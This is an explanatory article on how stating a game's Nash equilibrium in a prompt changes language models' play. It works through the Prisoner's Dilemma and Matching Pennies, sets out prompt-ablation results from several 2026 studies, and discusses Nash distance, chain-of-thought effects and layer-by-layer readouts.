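# Telling a language model the Nash equilibrium: how a stated equilibrium changes its play

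## Games, equilibria and what stating one can add

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Researchers have given some of its standard games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how the models act toward one another and toward people. The researcher describes the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with a move.

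Two prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous of these games, could differ by a single sentence. Both would explain that each player can cooperate or defect, and list what each player earns in every case. Only one would add that the game's Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. A model might play differently after reading that sentence, even though it doesn't change the game and a reader with some training could work it out from the numbers.

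Some experiments state the equilibrium in the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play four games, and their Prisoner's Dilemma prompt included the line "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal". They also stated the equilibrium for Matching Pennies, but not for the other two games. They note that a model that defects after reading the line may be following it rather than working anything out, so they reran the Prisoner's Dilemma without the line and found that removing it had no effect. Few others have made that comparison. Most of the remaining evidence comes from inference or from tests of related wording, such as payoff tables, and neither can replace a test that adds or removes the statement itself.

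### The Prisoner's Dilemma, cell by cell

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. Here is the one in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompt. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column at the same time. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

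A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defecting is the best response. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is again the best response. A dominant strategy is an action that gives a player a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the other players do. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy for Row and, because the game is symmetric, for Column too.

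A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. To find the equilibria of a small game, one can go through the cells and ask of each whether anybody would want to leave it:

- Both cooperate (3, 3). Row could defect and earn 5 instead of 3, and so could Column. This is not an equilibrium.
- Row cooperates, Column defects (0, 5). Row could defect too and earn 1 instead of 0. Not an equilibrium.
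- Row defects, Column cooperates (5, 0). Now Column has the same reason to switch. Not an equilibrium.
- Both defect (1, 1). A player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Nobody wants to leave, so this is an equilibrium.

Players may also use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions with set probabilities, for instance by tossing a coin. In some games this produces further equilibria, but not in this one. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row can expect 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting gives Row 1 + *q* more whatever *q* is, so any chance of cooperating lowers Row's expected payoff. The same holds for Column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

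Mutual defection is also a poor outcome, because both players would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation is therefore Pareto-better, which means it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Social welfare, in its simplest sense the sum of the players' payoffs, is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 at the equilibrium. A game is a social dilemma if its equilibrium leaves every player worse off than another available outcome. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for language models, uses the term more loosely for any game whose equilibrium is not the outcome with the highest welfare. This includes Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way.

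This game has been of interest from the start partly because what is stable in it differs from what is good. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have cared about the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural "solutions". A prompt that names the equilibrium therefore identifies what is stable but leaves open what a player should do.

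### Matching Pennies, where the only equilibrium is a mix

In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show a coin as heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium this time, because Column wants to switch whenever the coins match and Row wants to switch whenever they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. If Column does this, Row's expected payoff is 0 from either choice, so Row cannot gain by changing, and the same holds for Column.

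Any other mix gives the opponent a way to gain. If Column shows heads 60% of the time and Row knows this, Row can show heads every round, win 60% of the time, and gain an average of 0.2 points per round. A player's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows their pattern could gain from it. At 50/50, exploitability is zero.

If Column mixes 50/50, every strategy earns Row the same on average, including playing heads every time. So telling a model in a prompt that Column will mix evenly gives it no reason to do the same when it plays Row. The reason for Row to mix is that Column could exploit predictable play.

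### What a perfect reasoner would learn from the statement

Stating the equilibrium adds nothing in a game with a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the case for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Defecting yields 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects, so a reasoner who sees this and wants the higher payoff will defect without being told the equilibrium. Even if the statement reveals something about the other player, defecting is still the best response.

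This argument leans on an assumption that is harmless in theory and shaky in practice, namely that the numbers in the matrix capture what the player is after. In game theory payoffs stand for the player's whole evaluation of an outcome, so a player who cares about fairness has that concern built into the numbers. In a prompt they are points or dollars, and nothing guarantees that the model acts to get as many as it can. Prompts differ on this. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instructed their models to maximise their own cumulative payoff. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, listed earnings in dollars and gave no instruction to maximise them. A model that cooperates in spite of an equilibrium statement may have failed to understand it, or may be acting on some other aim, and the move alone does not show which. (The argument is also about a single round. Repetition can add other equilibria.)

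In a game without a dominant strategy, even a perfect reasoner may learn something from being told the equilibrium. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player needs only rationality and knowledge of their own strategies and payoffs to rule out a dominated action. The conditions theorists have found sufficient for Nash play in general are much stronger, because each player has to know what the others will choose, a requirement the article calls implausibly strong. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) gives the precise version for mixed strategies. In a two-player game, it is not enough for both players to know the payoffs and know that both are rational, but if they also know each other's conjectures, meaning the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions, then those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

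### Four things the sentence can do to a real model

Stating the equilibrium can supply an answer the model has not worked out, since models are not perfect reasoners and an equilibrium can be hard to find. Foster's experiments used a lopsided version of Matching Pennies in which Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, is *k* times a base amount, while Row's other prizes are one or two times that amount. Raising *k* makes Top more attractive to Row. Yet Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top stays at one half for every *k*, because Row's mix has to leave Column with no preference between Left and Right, and Column's prizes have not changed. Column must adjust instead, by playing Left with probability 1/*k*. The models did not play this equilibrium. With *k* at 8, all six of the models that Foster tested with reasoning switched on chose Top at least 95% of the time. Foster's prompt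 did not include the equilibrium probabilities. Stating them would give the model the result of a calculation it had apparently not made, though these data cannot show whether the model would use it. There is less room for this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the calculation is short and the answer is common in textbooks.

*Stating the equilibrium can give the model a forecast of the other player.* The model may read "both defect" as a prediction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this prediction is no use to a player who cares only about points. But a player who is willing to cooperate with a cooperator, and doesn't want to be the one left with 0, might defect because of it. How much to trust the forecast depends on facts the statement leaves out, such as whether the other player received the same prompt. If the other player never saw the statement, it is weak evidence about what that player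 will do.

Many games have several equilibria, and stating one can lead players to choose it over the others. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a game called HiLo, in which two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing high is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing low, because a player who switches while the other doesn't gets nothing. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses high with probability 1/3. Suppose both players' prompts include the true sentence "Both players choosing low is a Nash equilibrium." A player who expects the other to act on it should choose low, and if both do, they get 1 each instead of 2.

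The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out for reasons outside the payoffs, such as its name or the players' shared history, and so helps people coordinate. A stated equilibrium could well work as one. The wording also matters, since "The Nash equilibrium is both low" would be false in HiLo, where "the" wrongly implies that there is only one. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, so players don't have to choose between equilibria.

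A stated equilibrium can act as advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, game theorists read an equilibrium either as a recommendation about what players should do or as a description of what they will do. A bare equilibrium statement fits both readings. A model might treat the named action as the correct answer to a test question, much as a student would. It might instead treat the statement as a warning, particularly if the prompt also gives a reason to choose the other action, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's did by adding that mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal.

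Experimenters worry about wording that works as advice. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that introduces a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and adds that defecting is a great strategy, which the researchers thought would probably bias the results heavily. They compared several prompts in a pilot and kept the one with the most consistent results. The bias was only an expectation, and the example praises defecting without mentioning an equilibrium, so it is at most related to stating one. With people, advice from theory has had mixed results since the game's first years. The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments with "tutored" and "untutored" subjects around 1951, and neither group played as the standard argument for repeated defection would predict.

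### Naming an equilibrium and ordering one

Three sentences that look alike give a model different tasks. "The Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect" names an equilibrium and leaves the choice to the model. "Play the Nash equilibrium" is an instruction, but the model has to find the equilibrium itself. "Defect" is an instruction that requires no game theory. A model that defects after the last sentence has followed an instruction, but if it defects after the first, it may have taken the sentence as a forecast or a hint, or it may have been going to defect anyway. Its choice therefore has to be compared with its choice when the prompt lacks the sentence.

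The distinction is also useful for mixed strategies, because a player must both choose the probabilities and carry them out. Foster tested these two steps with separate prompts. The game prompt did not give the equilibrium probabilities or tell the model to randomise. The other prompt had no opponent or prizes, and told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter the rest of the time. No model did this reliably without a random-number tool. An equilibrium statement falls between these two prompts, since it gives the probabilities but does not tell the model to use them. If a model is told that the equilibrium of Matching Pennies is 50/50 and then shows heads nine times out of ten, it may have ignored the statement, or tried and failed to follow it.

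Experiments with human players have mostly studied something closer to giving instructions than to stating an equilibrium. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) gave people playing Chicken private recommendations from a third party, and they played differently than they did without them. But a private recommendation specifies one player's action, whereas an equilibrium statement describes a set of strategies and isn't directed at any particular player.

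### Measuring how far play is from equilibrium

To say whether a statement moved a model toward equilibrium, one needs a measure. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use Nash distance, which compares how often the players chose each action with the probabilities in the nearest equilibrium:

$$d = \min_{(\sigma_A^*,\,\sigma_B^*)\in E}\ \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix}\hat\mu_A-\sigma_A^*\\ \hat\mu_B-\sigma_B^*\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_2$$

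Here $\hat\mu_A$ and $\hat\mu_B$ are the observed frequencies for players A and B, $E$ is the set of the game's Nash equilibria, and $\sigma_A^*$ and $\sigma_B^*$ are the two players' strategies in one of them. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A value of zero means that the frequencies match an equilibrium exactly.

Suppose two players cooperate in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each player's frequencies, with cooperation listed first and defection second, are (1, 0). The only equilibrium is mutual defection, (0, 1) for each. The differences are 1 and −1 for each player, and the squares of all four add up to 4. The distance is the square root of 4, or 2, which is the maximum for this game. When both players cooperate equally often, the distance is twice the share of rounds in which each cooperates,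 so a distance of 0.04 over 50 rounds corresponds to one cooperative move by each player. The scale differs between games. In Matching Pennies, where the equilibrium is 50/50, the maximum distance is 1, reached when each player shows the same side every time.

The formula for Nash distance does not include payoffs, so a fall in distance is not in itself an improvement. If an equilibrium statement moved a pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma from constant cooperation to constant defection, the distance would fall from 2 to 0, but each player would earn 1 point per round instead of 3.

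The distance from equilibrium also doesn't depend on the order of moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report Matching Pennies runs in which a model played a copy of itself under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Their three larger models settled into strict alternation between heads and tails, in step with their copies. Each player showed each side exactly half the time, so the distance was 0.000. But the coins matched in nearly every round, and player A won each match. In two of the three pairings A won all 50 rounds and finished with 50 points to B's −50, and in the third A finished with 42 to B's −42, although B's prompt correctly showed that B profits from a mismatch. An opponent who noticed the alternation could have beaten either player every time, even though their distance was zero from an equilibrium strategy that can't be exploited.

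## Removing the stated equilibrium from a Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide the most direct evidence on how stating the equilibrium affects play in a social dilemma. In a small part of their study, they reran the Prisoner's Dilemma without the line that names its equilibrium. They call the statement "behaviorally inert", which fits their runs but is a broader claim than the test can support.

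### The models and the original prompt

The four models were Meta's Llama-3 8B and 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Both families date from 2024 and are old by the standards of late 2026.

In each run, a model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself (self-play). Before every move, each copy received a prompt that described it as a rational agent playing for real payoffs and told it to "maximize your own cumulative payoff over many rounds". The prompt then gave the game's name, the words "Classic social dilemma", and the equilibrium statement, "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal." It ended with the payoff matrix, a record of all earlier rounds, and a request for exactly one word, Cooperate or Defect. This format, in which the model must answer without writing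 any reasoning, is called direct mode.

The software picked each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs with the same prompt could differ. With the original prompt, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran the 8B model 15 times and each larger model 10 times.

The three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, earning each player 150 points over 50 rounds, compared with 50 for constant defection. The 8B cooperated 2% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported that all four models cooperated fully when they answered without reasoning. The current version reverses that finding for the 8B and withdraws several measurements of the models' internal workings, including one set produced by code that never worked as intended.

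### Five versions of the prompt

To find out which parts of the prompt produced the split between the 8B and the rest, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the original with four altered versions:

- The equilibrium statement is gone.
- The prompt no longer names the game.
- The payoffs are on a different scale, which changes the numbers but not the equilibrium.
- Neutral labels, meaning action names without social meaning, stand in for Cooperate and Defect.

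They tested these versions in direct mode only, with three to five runs for each model and prompt. Deleting the statement had little effect on how often the models cooperated:

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 91% |

The larger models also kept cooperating when the game's name was removed and when the scale was changed. Giving the two actions neutral labels changed the pattern of play in all four models, and the 8B no longer defected steadily. The procedure could therefore detect an effect of wording, even though deleting the sentence that stated the equilibrium did not change play.

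The 8B model defected 97% of the time even without the words "both defect" in the prompt, so copying those words can't be the main reason it defected with the original prompt.

The larger models never defected, whether or not they were told the equilibrium. For these models, this is evidence against the simplest explanation of how stating the equilibrium affects play, which is that a model treats "both defect" as the right answer and defects.

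### One sentence with two messages

The statement that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos deleted names an equilibrium and also describes mutual cooperation as Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is true of every outcome except mutual defection. If Row defects while Column cooperates, for example, any change that helps Column hurts Row. The prompt, however, applies the phrase only to mutual cooperation and introduces it with "but", so a reader could easily take it as a reason to cooperate.

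The two halves of the sentence may then have opposite effects. If "Nash: both defect" made a model more likely to defect and the rest made it more likely to cooperate, deleting both could leave its play unchanged. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos print the original prompt but not the version without the statement, so it is also unclear whether they deleted the second half. If they kept it, both prompts in the comparison included praise for cooperation.

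Four prompts would separate the effect of stating the equilibrium from that of the remark about cooperation: one with neither, one with only the equilibrium, one with only the remark, and one with both. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not run the prompt with only the equilibrium, which matters most here because it would show how a model plays when it is told that mutual defection is the equilibrium but is given nothing in favour of cooperation.

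Without the statement, Qwen2.5 72B cooperated less, moving toward the equilibrium. This is the only visible change in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results, and it would fit an effect of the second half. They count it as no change because the average cooperation rate of 91% came with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between runs. But no run can exceed 100%, so an average of 91% with that much variation means that at least one run had a cooperation rate of about 80% or lower. In all ten runs with the statement, the model never defected.

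Whether the result could easily be chance depends on how many runs went badly. Suppose that deleting the sentence had no effect and that exactly one run went badly across both groups. With three runs in the smaller group and ten in the larger, the bad run would fall in the smaller group 3 times in 13, or 23% of the time. With five runs in the smaller group, the figure is 33%, so one bad run there would be unremarkable. If there were two bad runs, the chance that both would fall in the smaller group is only 4% to 10%. The published average and spread are not enough to determine whether there were one or two bad runs. Ten or twenty more runs would probably have settled the question.

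### How much room the models had to move

A cooperation rate near 0% or 100% can hide an influence on the model. Suppose a sentence raises a model's chance of defecting on each move from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The ten runs with the original prompt contained 1,000 moves by each larger model, counting both copies, so even at the higher rate the expected number of defections would be 0.1. The same tenfold increase in the odds of defecting would be obvious in a model that defected half the time, because it would raise the defection rate to 91%.

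Somebody planning to use Llama-3 70B in this exact game can ignore an effect too weak to change any moves. But the effect matters a good deal for predicting what the same sentence would do in another game, or with a model whose choices are less fixed.

The 8B defected 97% of the time without the statement, so the statement could hardly have made it defect more. It could have made the 8B cooperate more, but it didn't. The larger models, except Qwen2.5 72B, almost always cooperated without the statement, so it could have made them defect much more often but could hardly have made them cooperate more. Qwen2.5 72B could have shifted either way, and it cooperated more often with the statement than without it.

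The moves provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each prompt from the second round on includes the record of earlier play. A record that repeats "You played Cooperate, Opponent played Cooperate" forty times strongly encourages a model to keep cooperating, whatever else the prompt contains. Only the opening moves are free of this influence, and three to five runs without the statement supply six to ten of them per model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recognise the general problem and treat each run, rather than each round, as one observation.

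Repeating the game also weakens the link between the statement and the model's instructions, which ask for the highest cumulative payoff over many rounds. Two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. "Nash: both defect" is correct for a single round, but a model could accept it and still have a reason to cooperate if it expected defection to provoke more defection. The experiment therefore does not show how the statement would affect play in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where that reason is absent.

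### What a model knows without being told

The model can recall the equilibrium from training without the sentence stating it, because the prompt still named the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the actions Cooperate and Defect. The experiment therefore measures what a reminder adds to the model's existing knowledge of the game.

Models often mention this background knowledge when asked to explain their decisions. *Framing the Game* (2025) gave Claude, Llama and GPT-4 a range of scenarios and asked for a decision and a justification. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the justifications mentioned game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma, as counted by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A mention does not prove that game theory shaped the decision, and the low end of the range shows that recognition is far from certain. Still, stating the equilibrium probably adds less when a model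 has already recognised the game.

Some researchers hide the game for this reason. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that never named the game or mentioned prisons or crimes, to avoid bias from a model recognising the scenario. The models answered with B or Y, for blue or yellow. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results suggest that neutral labels like these matter more than the missing name. The larger models kept cooperating when the game had no name, and stopped doing so reliably only when the actions had neutral labels.

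Every run without the statement was in direct mode, so nobody knows whether the statement matters when a model reasons before it answers. With the statement in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning moved Llama-3 70B from constant cooperation to almost constant defection. The model may have worked out from the payoffs that defection dominates, or it may have taken "Nash: both defect" from the prompt and justified it. A run with reasoning but without the statement would help distinguish these two explanations.

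### Neutral labels in 48 random games

The finding about labels rests on one game, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos checked it on 48 games with randomly generated payoffs. The prompts called each game a "Two-Player Decision Task", named the actions Circle and Square, and did not state any equilibrium. Six of the games were social dilemmas in which both players had a dominant strategy. The prompt for one of them showed player A these payoffs, with A's own payoff first in each cell:

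| | Opponent picks Square | Opponent picks Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks Square** | 5, 6 | 7, 2 |
| **A picks Circle** | 4, 8 | 6, 7 |

Square is the dominant strategy for both players, so the equilibrium is for both to choose Square, with payoffs of 5 and 6. Each would earn one point more if both chose Circle, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma without the familiar words. Two of the models reversed their earlier behaviour in it. Qwen2.5 72B, which had always cooperated in the named game, chose Circle, the cooperative action, only about 4% of the time. The 8B model, which had almost always defected, chose Circle about 95% of the time.

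The second of these results seems to conflict with Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's conclusion that no model locked into cooperation on any dilemma. Their results under greedy decoding contain further exceptions. In three of the 24 combinations of six dilemmas and four models, the players ended at a Nash distance of 1.96, just short of the maximum of 2. Two involved the 8B and one involved Qwen2.5 72B. The conclusion holds only if "locked" means cooperating in every round.

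These cases may not reflect a preference for cooperation. In another of the 48 games, which is not a social dilemma, the 8B model reached the maximum distance under greedy decoding by settling on an outcome that gave each player 5, while the equilibrium gave one player 5 and the other 8. The model apparently got stuck on a pair of actions that left neither player better off than at the equilibrium. With only a few runs per game, it is hard to distinguish cooperation from a tendency to repeat one symbol.

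Even with neutral labels, the models did not reliably play an equilibrium in the random games. Under ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5 72B came within a distance of 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5 32B in 17%, Llama-3 8B in 8%, and Llama-3 70B in none.

Research with a simpler game suggests the same thing. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) paired the Prisoner's Dilemma with the harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy and mutual cooperation is both the only equilibrium and the best outcome for the players. The actions were labelled green for cooperation and blue for defection. Models without a reasoning mode cooperated in the harmony game only around 60% of the time on average, across conditions that varied the other player's reputation, strategy and expressed emotion. Neither equilibrium play nor generosity explains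 their defections.

This complicates Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's main thesis, that equilibrium play in these models is suppressed by their response to particular words, not by a lack of competence. Their random games suggest that the models also lacked competence. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger models may have known the equilibrium and cooperated anyway, so stating it would tell them nothing new. In an unfamiliar game of circles and squares, they may not have found it, so a sentence such as "The Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose Square" would give them an answer they lacked.

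An effect would also have been easier to detect in those games. In the dilemma shown above, Llama-3 70B ended at a distance of 1.12, well away from both constant cooperation and the equilibrium, so its play could have shifted visibly in either direction. Adding a stated equilibrium to the six random dilemmas would have tested its influence better than deleting one from the most famous game in the field.

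### The nearest test on newer models

No other published experiment in a social dilemma appears to compare play with and without an equilibrium statement. The closest is in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which deleted a hint about how to share a burden equally. The equal share is an equilibrium in some versions of the game, but the prompt never called it one, so the result is evidence about related wording rather than about stating an equilibrium.

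Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a probability given in the prompt. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

At a catastrophe risk of 90%, all six players paying the equal share of 20 units is an equilibrium. If the other five pay, a player who also pays keeps 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can fill the pool alone, but it leaves each player with an expected 4 units. Players who all follow the hint therefore reach the better of the two outcomes. At a risk of 10%, paying the equal share is no longer an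 equilibrium, because paying nothing is worth 36 units on average. If all the players follow the hint, they are worse off, with 20 units each instead of an expected 36.

The original prompt hinted at the equal share in two places. Huynh and colleagues removed both phrases and had groups of six copies of the same model play again. These are the average total payments per player, out of a possible 40, over ten games at 10% risk and ten at 90%:

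| Model | With the hint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 40.0 |

Without the hint, three models paid about the same as before. They could work out the equal share by dividing the target among the players and rounds, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept paying exactly 2 every round. The hint had limited what the other two models paid. Without it they paid more, and Grok 4.20 gave away everything it had. Qwen3-235B's groups had usually missed the target with the hint, because most players paid nothing in the last round. Without it they reached the target but overpaid so much that they earned less.

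GPT-5.6 Luna's average payment was the same without the hint, but fewer players paid exactly 2 each round. Naming a precise course of action can thus make play more uniform without changing the average payment.

These results support the idea that deleting a redundant sentence changes little, although the same deletion can have a large effect on another model. They can't show what effect the word "equilibrium" would have had. The averages also combine games in which the equal share was an equilibrium with games in which it wasn't.

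In separate calls during the game, Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether paying the equal share and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it had the higher average payoff. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually picked the right plan and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments stayed almost the same. A model that can identify the better-paying plan without acting on it may fail to act on a stated equilibrium for the same reason. Another possible explanation is that the models were very cautious and accepted a lower average payoff to avoid the chance of losing everything.

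When the catastrophe risk is zero, there is nothing to protect and every unit paid in is lost, so paying nothing is the dominant strategy. Four of the five models paid anyway, with averages between 18.0 and 37.4 units. Replacing moral language such as "disaster" with neutral wording barely reduced the payments. Huynh and colleagues then kept the neutral wording and added that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4, and Qwen3-235B's from 18.1 to 4.8, but Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7.

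For those three models, stating the player's aim had the kind of effect one might have expected from stating the equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompt already included such an instruction, but their larger models cooperated anyway. This could be because cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can benefit a player if it keeps the other player cooperating, whereas paying into the pool at zero risk can never benefit the payer.

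## Reasoning toward the equilibrium, with and without help

Telling a model the equilibrium can move it toward defection only if it would otherwise have cooperated, and can give it the answer only if it could not have found the equilibrium itself. Both conditions depend on whether the model reasons before it moves. Reasoning may lead the model to the equilibrium without help, but it also gives the model a chance to use the information in the prompt.

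### Chain of thought in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the equilibrium statement only in direct mode. With the statement in place, they also tried two other endings to the prompt. One asked for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The other told the model that it could reason privately and that its opponent would not see the reasoning. These are the Nash distances after 50 rounds of self-play, with the standard deviation between runs:

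| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

A distance of 2 means constant cooperation and a distance of 0 means constant defection. Chain of thought therefore moved Llama-3 70B from always cooperating to almost always defecting. Qwen2.5 32B moved most of the way to constant defection on average, but its runs differed sharply. The ten runs averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so at least one must have ended above 1.5, with the players cooperating on most moves. The 8B model was already at the equilibrium and stayed there.

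Private reasoning had a weaker and less consistent effect. It moved the 8B model away from the equilibrium, to a distance that corresponds to each copy cooperating about a fifth of the time. The prompt allowed private reasoning without requiring it, which may explain some of the variation.

Reasoning doesn't bring play closer to equilibrium in every game. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting stag alone. In direct mode, all four models settled on stag, and both players hunting stag is an equilibrium. Chain of thought raised the distance from equilibrium to 0.29 for the 8B model and 0.21 for Qwen2.5 72B.

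All of these Prisoner's Dilemma runs included the statement of the equilibrium, so we can't tell how much of the change it caused. Other experiments give conflicting hints about what reasoning does by itself. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave four models a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both players defected in nine or ten of every ten trials, which suggests that reasoning alone can lead models to defect.

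*The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how longer records of past play affect cooperation, suggests otherwise. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, close relatives of two of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models, often cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without reasoning. Reasoning caused large drops in cooperation in harder games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, it cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation from 85% to 8%. Since reasoning alone often left these models cooperating in the simpler game, the equilibrium statement may have contributed to the defection of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 70B model. This is a guess, because the prompts and models differ between the two studies.

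More reasoning does not guarantee equilibrium play. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models and found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently produce better choices. In their basic Prisoner's Dilemma, the value they fitted for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 implies that it defected at most about 57% of the time, whereas it defected every time in Hua and colleagues' trials.

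### A readout taken before the reasoning begins

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined how the predictions of three of the models changed from layer to layer. Each layer of a language model revises an internal state, and a last step turns the final state into a probability for every possible next word. Applying that step after each layer shows which word the model would favour if it stopped there. With only the two action words counted, the 8B model favoured defection through about three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperation then rose to 0.952 just before the end and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. For Llama-3 70B, the probability of cooperation peaked at 0.970 and ended at 0.821. Qwen2.5 72B strongly favoured defection in its middle layers, then its probability of cooperation jumped to 0.970 and ended at 0.589.

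The paper is wrong to claim that the ranking of the three final values matches how the models played under chain of thought. The mistake comes from reading the 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when it means constant defection. By the final values, the 70B is the most cooperative and the 8B the least. Under chain of thought, Qwen2.5 72B cooperated most, about 15% of the time, followed by the 8B at about 2%, and the 70B almost never cooperated.

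There is little reason to expect a match. The readout comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it can't reflect what the model concludes by reasoning. The prompts also contained invented records in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. The final values fit direct play somewhat better, because the 8B model defected in direct play while the other two cooperated.

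The readout provides one more test of the equilibrium statement. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos deleted the statement, the 8B's final readout for cooperation stayed between 0.359 and 0.393. Unlike the 8B's cooperation rate, a readout of 0.393 could have moved visibly in either direction, so it is less likely that the statement had a large hidden influence on the 8B's initial leaning.

The final readout is a poor guide to the 8B model's moves. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task, the readout stayed in the same narrow range, but under greedy decoding the model's cooperation rose from 2% of the time to every round.

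### Recent models already defect in a single round

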